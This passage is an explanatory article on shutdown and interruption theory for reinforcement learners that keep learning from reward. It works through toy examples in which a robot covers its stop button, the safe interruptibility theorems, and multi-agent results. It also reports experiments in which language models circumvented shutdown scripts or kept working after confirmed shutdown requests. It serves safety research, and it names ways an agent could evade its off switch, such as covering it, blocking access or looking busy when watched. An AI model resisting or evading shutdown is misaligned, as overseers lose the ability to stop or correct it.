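# Shutdown and interruption theory for agents that keep learning from reward

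## Agents that keep learning from reward, and why stopping them is a problem

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defines the problem roughly as designing an artificial agent that stops when people ask it to, does not try to keep them from asking, and otherwise does its job well. Much of the mathematics on this problem concerns agents that learn from reward. Between 2010 and 2021, researchers proved several results about when such agents will let people interrupt them, switch them off or correct them. Attention then moved to language models, which are quite unlike the agents in the proofs. The older results matter again because several well-funded laboratories now aim to build agents that learn from reward for as long as they run. Whether the results hold for these agents depends on each proof's assumptions, which are hard to judge without knowing the basics of reinforcement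 learning.

### Reinforcement learning in a greenhouse

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. For example, a robot might learn to pick tomatoes in a greenhouse, with a stop button on its side. At each time step, the robot is in some situation, called its state, and takes one of the available actions. It then enters a new state and receives a number, called the reward.

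This example needs only three states: running with the button exposed, running with the button covered, and off. Each step of picking earns a reward of 1. While the button is exposed, the robot can instead spend a step taping a sheet of plastic over it, which earns nothing and leaves the button covered permanently. If the robot picks with the button exposed, there is a one in ten chance that a worker presses it at the end of that step. Once off, the robot stays off and earns 0 from then on. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in the field. "Markov" means that the present state includes everything relevant to what happens next.

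The robot's task is to maximize its return, the sum of the rewards it collects over time. Because that sum could grow without limit, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that picks forever because its button is covered collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. "Always pick" is a policy, and so is "cover the button, then always pick". Write V for the return from always picking, starting with the button exposed. The robot earns 1 now and has a 0.9 chance of still running at the next step, so V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. Covering the button first wastes a step and is worth 10 from the next step on, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The comparison changes with the discount factor:

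| Discount factor γ | Always pick | Cover the button, then pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.76 | 3.16 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.00 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 99.00 |

The robot earns more by leaving the button alone when its discount factor is below about 0.76, and more by covering it when the factor is higher. At 0.99, covering the button earns more than ten times as much. The robot has no built-in goal of surviving, but its reward ends when it is shut down, and the more weight it gives to the distant future, the more it loses. This is a simple example of the shutdown problem, and it shows why an agent built for long-term goals is a harder case than one that answers a question and is done.

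The figures 5.26 and 9 are Q-values. A Q-value is the return an agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows a given policy afterwards, so it depends on both the action and the policy. If the robot picks now but plans to cover the button at the next step, the Q-value of picking rises from 5.26 to 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 9 = 8.29, which is still less than the 9 for covering at once.

A real robot does not know these probabilities. It starts with guesses and corrects them from experience. It also occasionally tries an action at random, which is called exploration, because otherwise it might never find out what the plastic sheet does. Suppose its table of guesses has 5 for picking and 8 for covering. The robot picks, earns 1, and nobody presses the button. An algorithm called Sarsa uses the guess for the action the robot takes next. If the robot picks again, the new evidence for picking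 is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Another algorithm, Q-learning, uses the highest guess in the table whatever the robot does next, so its evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Each algorithm then moves the old guess of 5 slightly towards its evidence. If it moves a tenth of the way, the new guess is 5.05 with Sarsa and 5.32 with Q-learning.

Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it learns the value of the behavior the robot actually follows, including its random actions. Q-learning is off-policy and uses the same data to learn the value of a different policy, in this case the best one. This difference affects what a robot learns from having someone take over.

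A table can hold the values of three states, but a robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice. Practical systems therefore store their values in a neural network, which generalizes from the images it was trained on to new ones. This is a form of function approximation. It makes learning feasible but inexact, because correcting one value also changes others. Many systems also learn a model of how the world responds and use it to plan. Without a model, a robot has to discover the plastic sheet by chance, but with a good one it could work out what the sheet is good for before ever touching it.

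### Who is building continual learners

Most AI systems today learn in one phase and work in another. A continual learner keeps changing its behavior from experience for as long as it runs, with no separate training phase. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, considers the word "continual" redundant. "All learning is continual," he said on *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital.

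*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Sutton and David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo, is the best-known case for such agents. They argue that the supply of human data that can still improve a strong model is running out, and that data from agents' own interactions with the world will replace it. They expect each agent to have one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's resting heart rate, exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Today, an expert often judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. A health agent might follow one person for months, a science agent might pursue a new material for years, and either might accept a short-term loss for a later gain, which corresponds to a discount factor close to 1 in the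 greenhouse example.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own over long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and so require "a high bar of trust and responsibility". They also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behavior distresses people and change course, and its designers could adjust a faulty reward along the way. They also list the ability to learn to work around malfunctioning hardware as a benefit, but this could lead an agent to work around its stop button too. The greenhouse robot's reward doesn't distinguish an exposed stop button from faulty hardware, since both sometimes prevent tomatoes from being picked.

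Both authors have since founded companies. Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, left John Carmack's Keen Technologies in July 2026 to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They work from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent will constantly need to revise what it has learned. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and its distant goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a few lightbulbs.

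The work so far is mostly a design. The abstract of Sutton's NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, outlines an agent that learns a model of its world and plans with it, and whose components all learn continually. The agent would also keep inventing its own subtasks, learn to solve them, and plan with the solutions. Sutton says parts of the design must wait for deep learning that can continue indefinitely without degrading. Networks that keep training tend to lose what they learned earlier. Sutton told Sequoia's hosts that this failure, known as catastrophic forgetting, is "totally curable". In July, BetaKit described the company as still in its earliest stages.

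Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), also invested, and describes the aim as systems that go beyond human knowledge by "learning continuously". Two of the company's private investors, Huang and Lin, call the planned system a superlearner in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They say it would discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with no pre-training. There is little yet to test these descriptions against, because in September the company was ten months old and had no product, as Constantin (2026) noted in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*.

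The two companies differ in where their agents are meant to learn, which matters for shutdown. Silver's are to learn by acting in simulated worlds, where an engineer can restart everything after a mistake. Sutton and Javed doubt that any simulator is rich enough and want agents to learn at run time, in a world that can't be reset. An agent that learned in simulation and was then deployed with frozen weights would not be a continual learner.

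The shift may also never come. The strongest systems of late 2026 are language-model agents, which are already trained partly by reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Silver's argument that language models only recombine what people have written applies less well to models that also learn from the results of their own attempts. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, written for Google DeepMind's institute, lists a technological paradigm shift as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with scaling up present methods, better coordination among agents, and self-improvement. A mixture of current and new methods is at least as plausible as a clean break. Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning broadly enough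 to include a model that adapts to feedback within its context while its weights stay fixed. A language-model agent that carries memories from job to job for a year would already share some of a continual learner's properties.

### A working switch and a willing agent

When people say they can stop an agent, they might mean that the switch works or that the agent has no incentive to interfere with it.

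Current guidance for industry is mainly about the off switch. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a consensus on AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and a companion report on AI agents lists interruptibility among ten principles. Under this principle, operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions at any moment, and the agent must have no way to tamper with the controls. Developers should therefore build the override into the system that runs the agent, outside the agent's own reasoning, much like moving the greenhouse robot's button off the robot and into a locked room.

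That is sensible engineering, and it removes the plastic sheet from the robot's options, but it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid being switched off. With γ = 0.9, never getting switched off is worth 10 and ordinary picking is worth 5.26, so any other way of making a press less likely is worth up to 4.74 to the robot. It might block the door to the locked room, or learn to look busy whenever the worker walks past. The companion report acknowledges that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or circumvent shutdown, but it excludes agents that work exactly as their engineers built them and pursue the wrong goal. The formal literature is mostly about such agents.

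In the literature, an agent is called corrigible if it has no incentive to resist or manipulate shutdown or correction by the people entitled to order it. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, required more. In Thorstad's summary, their corrigible agent also refrains from deceiving its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system evolves. This last condition is the demanding one for an agent that keeps learning, because if inspectors certify the agent in March, experience will have changed it by June. Stopping too readily is also a defect. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose formulation Thorstad discusses, requires that the agent try neither to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed nor to cause it to be pressed.

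Researchers dispute how strong the incentive to resist will be in practice. Thorstad objects that arguments from self-preservation show less than they seem to, because staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, such as respect for what people want. The greenhouse example supports this. If covering the button carried a penalty of more than 3.74, then 9 minus the penalty would fall below 5.26 and always picking would be the better policy. But the designers would have to anticipate the plastic sheet, the blocked door, and any other method that a planner with a good model of the greenhouse might find. Thorstad is right that an incentive to resist does not follow merely from having a goal, but it does follow from a narrow reward and a long horizon, together with some available means of interfering. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would have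 at least the long horizon and a wide choice of means.

### What language models do when told to stop

No capable continual learner exists to test, but researchers have now run many shutdown tests on language models. In one, reported by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and went on to further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4, whose rate fell to 2% once the instruction took priority over all others. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much larger test, with 63,000 trials on seven models. The researchers inserted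 shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and gave each model a way to check the operator's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions taken from real developers' work. In earlier runs without the signature check, several models failed to comply far more often on the command-line tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 47.5% of trials, compared with 11.7% with the check, and Fable 5 in 23%, compared with zero. Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of these failures, since some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway, citing unfinished work. Models can also stop when they shouldn't. Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake shutdown requests that the researchers had planted in files.

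In both experiments, the results depended heavily on wording and context. Thorstad adds that a team at DeepMind eliminated the remaining resistance in three models just by explaining how to shut down. That is reassuring about language models, which learned from human text what an instruction is. Explanation may not work on an agent that learns only from reward in its environment. To the greenhouse robot, the spoken word "stop" is just another sound, and it affects behavior only if heeding it has led to more reward in the past. A designer could arrange for that, and Silver and Sutton do imagine users who state their goals in words. But the agent would then have learned to obey because obeying brought reward, and an agent that keeps learning can unlearn this if the reward stops.

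### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

A trained agent need not maximize reward, though so far we have treated the robot as if it does. The learning algorithm uses reward to strengthen some behaviors and weaken others. If the red objects in training were ripe tomatoes, the robot may learn to go after red objects, and it would then go after a red watering can just as readily. Thorstad mentions this kind of failure, in which a goal that worked well in training generalizes badly, and also cites work that questions whether goal maximization describes artificial agents at all. A theorem about maximizers therefore applies to a trained agent only as far as the agent behaves like one. A robot that never came across the plastic sheet may leave its button exposed for years, regardless of the Q-values. Continual learning makes this somewhat less reassuring, because reward keeps shaping the agent's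 behavior and can still correct a habit that reduces its reward. How close that brings an agent to a true maximizer is an open empirical question.

### Five questions for every result

Each formal result about interruption or shutdown depends on assumptions. Asking five questions reveals which of those assumptions a continual learner is most likely to break.

1. Must the world stay fixed, and must every state be reachable again? Many proofs let the agent return to each state without end, in a world whose rules never change. The greenhouse robot cannot come back from being off, and its plastic sheet never comes loose. The big world hypothesis amounts to a denial that a real agent will ever find itself in such a world.

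2. Must learning and exploration die away? A typical proof that an algorithm settles on the right values shrinks its corrections, and often its random trials, towards zero. A continual learner keeps both going, so it may never arrive at the behavior that the theorem describes.

3. Must values be exact? In the greenhouse the gap between covering the button now and covering it one step later is 9 against 8.29, and an error of a tenth in either figure could reverse the order. Neural networks make errors of that size and larger.

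4. What must the agent know, or not know, about its reward and its own switch? Some safety arguments need the agent to be unsure what its reward is, and others need it to take no account of the button. An agent that observes its reward at every step and learns a model of its surroundings, people and buttons included, may satisfy neither condition for long.

5. Does the result cover interruption, shutdown or a change of reward? An interruption is a temporary override, as when a worker steers the robot out of the way for a minute. Shutdown ends its activity for good, or until someone restarts it. A change of reward leaves it running and sets it to work on something else, cucumbers for instance. A robot could put up with the worker's steering every day and still cover its button.

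## The 2016 theorems on interruptions that a learner does not learn to avoid

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 a step, or go outside and bring boxes in for a reward of 1 each, because that work matters more. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, its owner shuts it down and carries it inside. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9, that going outside takes one unrewarded step, and that the robot then handles one box per step for as long as it stays out. Sorting forever is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it never rained, going out would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But if each step outside has an even chance of ending indoors with nothing earned, going out is worth only about 3.1, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. The owner only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has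 taught it to neglect the more important job. A robot that could reach its own stop button might learn to disable it for the same reason.

Many roboticists want a machine to learn from being stopped. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe avoiding interventions as a common training goal and show how it can go wrong. In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An algorithm that learned only to avoid stops kept the lander away from the ground. Orseau and Armstrong, by contrast, assume that the designers have given the robot the right reward, so the robot has nothing to learn about the task from an interruption. They ask how to keep interruptions from affecting what the robot learns.

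### Moving the override into the agent

In the rainy warehouse, carrying boxes appears to lead indoors half the time, so the learner mistakes the interruption for part of how the world works. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. For a few steps, the robot follows someone else's rule and drives inside. It learns from those steps what driving inside does, and its estimate of what carrying boxes does doesn't change.

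An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I looks at the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, for instance 1 when an operator has sent a stop signal or the robot is at the edge of a cliff. The interruption policy σ says what to do during the override, such as stop or step back. The cap θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the override takes effect. If π is the agent's own policy, which they call the base policy, the agent actually follows

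θI · σ + (1 − θI) · π

so it obeys σ with probability θI and π otherwise.

The cap is odd because it makes the agent ignore some valid stop signals. Suppose that the robot's state includes whether the button is down, and that a press always halts it. The robot then never gets evidence about picking tomatoes while the button is down, so the table entry for that action keeps its initial guess. If that guess is low, the robot expects less reward after a press and has a reason to prevent one. A robot that occasionally ignores a press learns that picking works just as well with the button down, and its estimates stop depending on the press. Orseau and Armstrong require θ to rise to 1 over time, so that in the limit the agent obeys every signal.

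The construction has two practical requirements. First, an override has to work through actions the robot already has, so picking the robot up and carrying it off, as a person does in the original story, doesn't fit unless driving indoors can stand in for being carried. Second, the learner must record the action the robot executed, not the one its policy chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, note that recording the chosen action makes the learner treat the override as part of the environment again, and Q-learning then learns to take it into account.

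### What counts as safe

A learner is safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. To state this exactly, let hₜ be everything that has happened to the interrupted agent up to step t. Let B(hₜ) be the highest return that any policy could collect from that point on without further interruptions, and V(hₜ) the return that the agent's base policy would collect, again without any. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and σ, there is some schedule of caps rising to 1 for which

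B(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1.

This is the strong version. The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero, so an agent that never quite stops experimenting can still satisfy it.

An agent that maximizes its reward will often fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this using a two-state environment with discount factor γ = 0.5. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a gives 1 and action b gives 0. Interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take action b.

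Without interruptions, always taking a is best and is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With interruptions, the first step still earns 1, but the second earns 1 only with probability 1 − θ. Even if every later step earned 1, those steps would add 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. The total is therefore at most 1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.5, or 2 − θ/2. At θ = 0.5 that is 1.75, and later interruptions lower the true value further. An agent that always takes b in state 1 never enters state 2, is never interrupted, and earns 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

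Once θ reaches 0.5, the agent gets more reward by avoiding interruptions. But if the interruptions stopped, the agent that avoided them would still get 1.8 when it could get 2. That gap of 0.2 never shrinks, so the agent fails even the weak test. The safely interruptible agent keeps walking into state 2 and gets less than 1.75. Designers who want safe interruptibility have to accept some loss of reward for as long as the interruptions continue.

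### The term that lets interruptions in

In symbols, the update that Q-learning and Sarsa share is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · evidence

Here α is the step size, which was 0.1 in the first section's example. The two algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of the next state, s′.

| Algorithm | Evidence for taking a in s | Where the next action comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) | The highest entry in the table for s′ |
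| Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) | The action executed next, including any override |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) | A fresh draw from the agent's own base policy |

In the two-state world, the correct entries are 2 for a and 1.9 for b in state 1, and 2 for a and 1 for b in state 2. If an agent with this table takes a in state 1 and the override then forces b in state 2, Q-learning's evidence for a in state 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which equals the current entry. Sarsa's evidence is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With θ at 0.5, Sarsa's evidence averages 1.75, which is below the 1.9 for b, so the agent starts to avoid state 2. The override affects Sarsa's estimates only through the executed next action. Orseau and Armstrong therefore repair Sarsa by replacing that action in the update with one that the base policy would have chosen, whether or not the agent carries it out.

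"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense and that ordinary Sarsa is not, even in the weak sense. The positive results assume bounded rewards and a finite world in which every state can be reached from every other. The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that the agent doesn't stop learning too early (their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite). The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often despite the overrides, while its own random exploration shrinks to zero. Under these conditions, Q-learning converges to the correct values whatever behavior produced the data, by a standard theorem. An override changes only the behavior, so Q-learning learns the same values with or without it.

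Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to any rule for modifying actions, including a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene. Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether the equation it solves has a term for the modification. They also showed that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods does not determine this, since Safe Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides. The gridworld tests in the next section largely support this account.

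Suppose that, while the greenhouse robot's button is exposed, a worker uses it in one step out of five to make the robot stand still for that step, and that the plastic sheet would prevent this. Q-learning values actions as if there were no overrides, in which case covering the button would only waste a step. With γ = 0.9, it values picking at 10 and covering at 9, so it leaves the button uncovered. Sarsa counts the idle steps and settles on 8.90 for picking and 9 for covering, so it covers the button.

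### Planners in any computable world

The real world cannot be listed in a finite table, and some mistakes in it cannot be undone. Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to answer the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They looked for a counterexample among ideal agents, which no computer could run but which allow the question to be stated precisely.

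The best-known ideal agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which plans for every computable world, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI may explore too little to find the best behavior, so "Safely Interruptible Agents" uses an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011. This agent works through a numbered list of possible worlds and follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. It also occasionally acts at random for a stretch, and these stretches slowly get longer.

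Those stretches rule out wrong worlds only if enough of them run without interruption. In the original design, a stretch starts at step t with probability 1/t, so θ can rise only as fast as 1 − 1/log(log t). After a billion steps, the agent would still obey only 67% of stop signals. Orseau and Armstrong start the stretches with a probability on the order of 1/√t, so that θ can follow 1 − 1/log t and reach about 95% after the same number of steps. They also keep the plan fixed between stretches to simplify the proof. With these changes, the agent is weakly safely interruptible in every deterministic computable world.

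So the ability to plan ahead does not by itself make an agent resist interruption. But the definition of safe interruptibility covers less than its name suggests, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, however it got there. Suppose a random stretch leads the greenhouse robot to tape over its button. The best it can do from then on is pick tomatoes with the button covered. If it does that, there is no gap between its behavior and the best available, so it counts as safely interruptible even though it has no working button. Because the random stretches never stop, an accident like this is almost certain to happen eventually. One response, discussed in a later section, is to use agents that hand control to a mentor before a risky step.

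### Two cars on a narrow road

The theorems so far concern one learner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and often takes over to brake, while Bob sits in the car behind and never touches the controls. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam fears a collision and won't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. Adam's brakes still work, but he is afraid to use them when the road turns icy.

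Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not work for two learners, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and the learners may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore do not require optimal behavior. Their alternative, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions. The agents must still try every action in every state infinitely often as θ rises to 1. The probability of any particular update, given the current tables, the state and the action taken, must not depend on θ.

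If every agent sees what all the others did, Q-learning meets both conditions. It fails when each agent sees only its own action, which is the less demanding and more common arrangement. The proof uses two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose that the second agent already prefers 1 and explores at random in a fifth of its steps. It then plays 0 in 10% of steps without interruptions, but in only 1% when θ is 0.9. Because the first agent can't see the second's actions, it learns from the second's interruptions that playing 0 hardly ever earns a reward.

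The fix is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to discard any step with an interruption. In the remaining steps, the second agent plays 0 in 10% of cases regardless of θ, so the first agent learns correctly.

Orseau and Armstrong warned that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that this happens when the deleted steps are those that led to a particular place, because the agent will conclude that it can't get there. Their proof avoids the problem because an interruption depends on the situation before the step, not on how the step turns out. If a worker halts the greenhouse robot after it has rolled into the seedling room, the halted steps should therefore be removed, but not the step that took it through the door.

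The method also needs someone to send the signal. A single operator can do this within its own fleet, but a continual learner that works among other companies' machines and people who interrupt each other all day would mostly not receive the signal.

### Learning that never settles

Orseau and Armstrong wrote that the real issue arises with an agent that constantly learns and adapts to a changing environment. If an agent has finished learning, its designers can freeze its policy and add an override. But their theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a fixed environment, with step sizes and exploration that decrease over time, so strictly speaking they don't apply to the agents that motivated them.

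Endless exploration does the least damage. An agent that keeps acting at random on one step in twenty never fully matches the best policy, so it fails the definition. But interruptions don't cause this shortfall, and Q-learning's table still converges to the same values.

A changing world matters more, because the learner's estimates then lag behind the values Q-learning is converging toward. At any moment those values still don't depend on the override, but interruptions affect how long the lag is. If a worker keeps steering the robot out of the far aisle, the robot's estimate for that aisle may date from before the tomatoes there ripened.

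An agent in a changing world also can't let its step sizes shrink to zero, or it would stop adapting. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, analyzed Q-learning with an exact table and a constant step size. The entries keep fluctuating around an average that differs from the correct values by an amount roughly proportional to the step size. The difference depends on the world and on the behavior that generated the data, and overrides change that behavior. Interruptions can therefore affect the average values Q-learning learns, though the effect shrinks with the step size. In the greenhouse, picking leads covering by 1, so a small enough effect would not change the robot's choice on average, but the fluctuations might change it for a while. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests with a fixed learning rate, individual runs of Safe Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, switched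 back and forth between strategies.

El Mhamdi and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy in these conditions. It concerns individual updates rather than the final result, so Q-learning can satisfy it with a constant step size. They acknowledge that, even under this definition, interruptions make some entries update more often than others and can push the learner towards one of several possible outcomes.

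These results assume discounting. An agent that runs indefinitely might instead maximize its average reward per step, in which case the protection can fail. Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, compared discounted and average-reward Q-learning. The discounted version tends toward the same values however often the agent visits each state. If all Q-table entries share one step size, the average-reward version generally tends toward wrong values that depend on how often the agent takes each action.

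Without discounting, interruptions can change which action an agent prefers, even in a world with a single state. Action a earns 1 and action b earns 0.9. The entries in the table grow without limit, and only the differences between them matter. An entry that gets fewer updates tends to fall behind, which makes each of its updates larger, until it rises as fast as the others. Suppose that overrides often replace a with b, so that the agent executes a 45% of the time and b 55%. When b's entry is higher, each update of b raises it by 0.9 (times the step size), an average of 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495 per step. For a's entry to rise as fast, each of its updates must add 0.495/0.45 = 1.1, which happens when it is 0.1 below b's. The agent ends up preferring b, the worse action, because the overrides often stopped it from taking a.

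Chen and Nanda's remedy gives each entry its own step size, which shrinks each time the agent updates that entry. This restores the right target in a fixed world. For a version that never stops adapting, they offer simulations but no proof yet.

### Values stored in a network

Correcting one value in a neural network also changes others, so the network fits best where it has the most data, and interruptions change where the data is concentrated.

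In the simplest case, the greenhouse robot keeps a single value for picking, which covers both a sunny aisle, where picking is worth 10, and a shady one, where it is worth 6. Packing crates is worth 7.5. If the robot spends equal time in both aisles, its value for picking averages 8, so it picks. If workers keep steering it out of the sunny aisle, so that only a quarter of its picking happens there, the average falls to 7 and it switches to packing crates. This happens even though Q-learning keeps the override out of each individual update, because the override still changes how much each aisle counts toward the average.

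El Mhamdi and colleagues warned that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into. They suggested storing past experience and replaying more of what happened long after any interruption. They thought this would likely solve the problem but left it for future work. This method would not help Oak Lab, whose algorithms are meant to learn without storing or replaying data.

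Value estimates need to be more accurate when the horizon is long. When Q-learning ignores overrides, the robot loses exactly one step's reward by covering the greenhouse button, whatever the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, leaving the button uncovered is worth 10 and covering it is worth 9. The values are 100 and 99 at γ = 0.99, and 1,000 and 999 at γ = 0.999, where an error of a tenth of a percent could be enough to make the robot cover the button. An approximate version of this safeguard is therefore least reliable for the agents with the most to gain from avoiding interruption.

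Interruptions can cause trouble even when an agent is not learning. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates a drone whose network carries a memory from step to step. During an override, the memory keeps updating on observations from maneuvers that the network did not choose. Collisions became more likely after the network regained control. The best of three redesigned networks had 74% fewer of these collisions than the standard one and flew no worse when uninterrupted. All three take information about the interruption as an input, which is sensible in a drone that has finished learning. But a drone still learning from reward could use that input to connect interruptions with lost reward, which Orseau and Armstrong set out to prevent.

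### The switch as part of the world

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, argued that the result leaves out the most important case, in which an agent predicts an interruption before anyone has ever pressed the button. The method does not help there because it changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption. An advanced agent that knew about the code that makes it interruptible would also have no reason to preserve that code.

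The ideal planner in Orseau and Armstrong's last theorem looks ahead but does not learn to avoid interruptions, so foresight alone does not cause avoidance. The planner doesn't learn to avoid them because it falsely assumes that its future actions will be the ones it chooses. Its models predict how the world responds to its actions, but they never represent an override as an event in the world, so nothing it observes can correct the assumption.

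A continual learner with a camera and a learned model might well correct it. It could see the worker, the button and its own wheels stopping. If its model predicts the results of its commands, the model will come to include the fact that a press cancels them. Planning with that model gives the robot Sarsa's ranking, with covering at 9 and picking at 8.90. This can happen before the first press if the robot has watched workers stop other machines. The theorems still hold, but they guarantee only the best behavior in the world as the agent's model describes it, and that behavior now includes covering the button. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers can use the assumptions built into an algorithm to blind an agent to parts of its environment. If the agent is meant to keep improving its model of everything around it, the designers would have to prevent its learning from undoing that blindness.

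The results also have little bearing on shutdown. In the first section's greenhouse, a press turned the robot off for good, which violates the condition that every state be reachable from every other. Q-learning there learns to cover the button, although it is "safely interruptible". How Q-learning values a press depends largely on how the software records the stop. If the software records the end of all reward, Q-learning treats the press as a serious loss. If it records a pause in a place where picking could resume, the press does not lower the values in the table. Designers could therefore extend the theorem some way towards shutdown by making every stop a long pause, but the agent would again rely on a false prediction of its future. The theorems do not cover changes to the reward, since they assume that the reward is correct and stays the same.

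### What Orseau and Armstrong left open

The 2016 paper leaves open whether θ, the cap on the probability that the agent obeys a stop signal, could rise faster. It gives two schedules for an agent in a finite world. If θ follows 1 − 1/log t, the agent obeys 99% of stop signals only after about 10⁴³ steps. If θ instead follows 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state, it reaches 99% after 10,000 visits to that state, but a robot with a camera may never see the same image twice. Under *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), operators should be able to stop an agent at any point, which no cap below 1 allows. El Mhamdi and colleagues chose similarly slow schedules for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. The cap can rise faster when interruptions are rarer, so the conflict is milder than it looks. An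 agent might also ignore stop signals only in a simulator, where doing so harms nobody, provided that what it learns there carries over to the real world.

They also asked whether policy-search methods, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that collect the most reward, can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's analysis suggests that the standard versions cannot. These methods score a policy by the reward it actually earns, so the score reflects any reward lost to overrides. In the two-state world, such a method would score accepting interruption below 1.75 and avoiding it at 1.8, so it would choose to avoid interruption.

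The last question concerns scheduled interruptions, such as maintenance at two o'clock every night. The agent should prepare by finishing or putting down its work, without trying to prevent the interruption. Safe interruptibility gives the wrong behavior here, because an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted again will pick up a full crate at one minute to two. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might require a completely different solution. A continual learner that runs for years on such a schedule would face this problem every night.

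## Which learning algorithms disable an off switch

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems for practical learners apply to agents that keep their values in an exact table. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents with neural networks behave the same way. Researchers still use their test, a small simulated warehouse in which an agent can disable its own off switch.

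### When pressing the button pays

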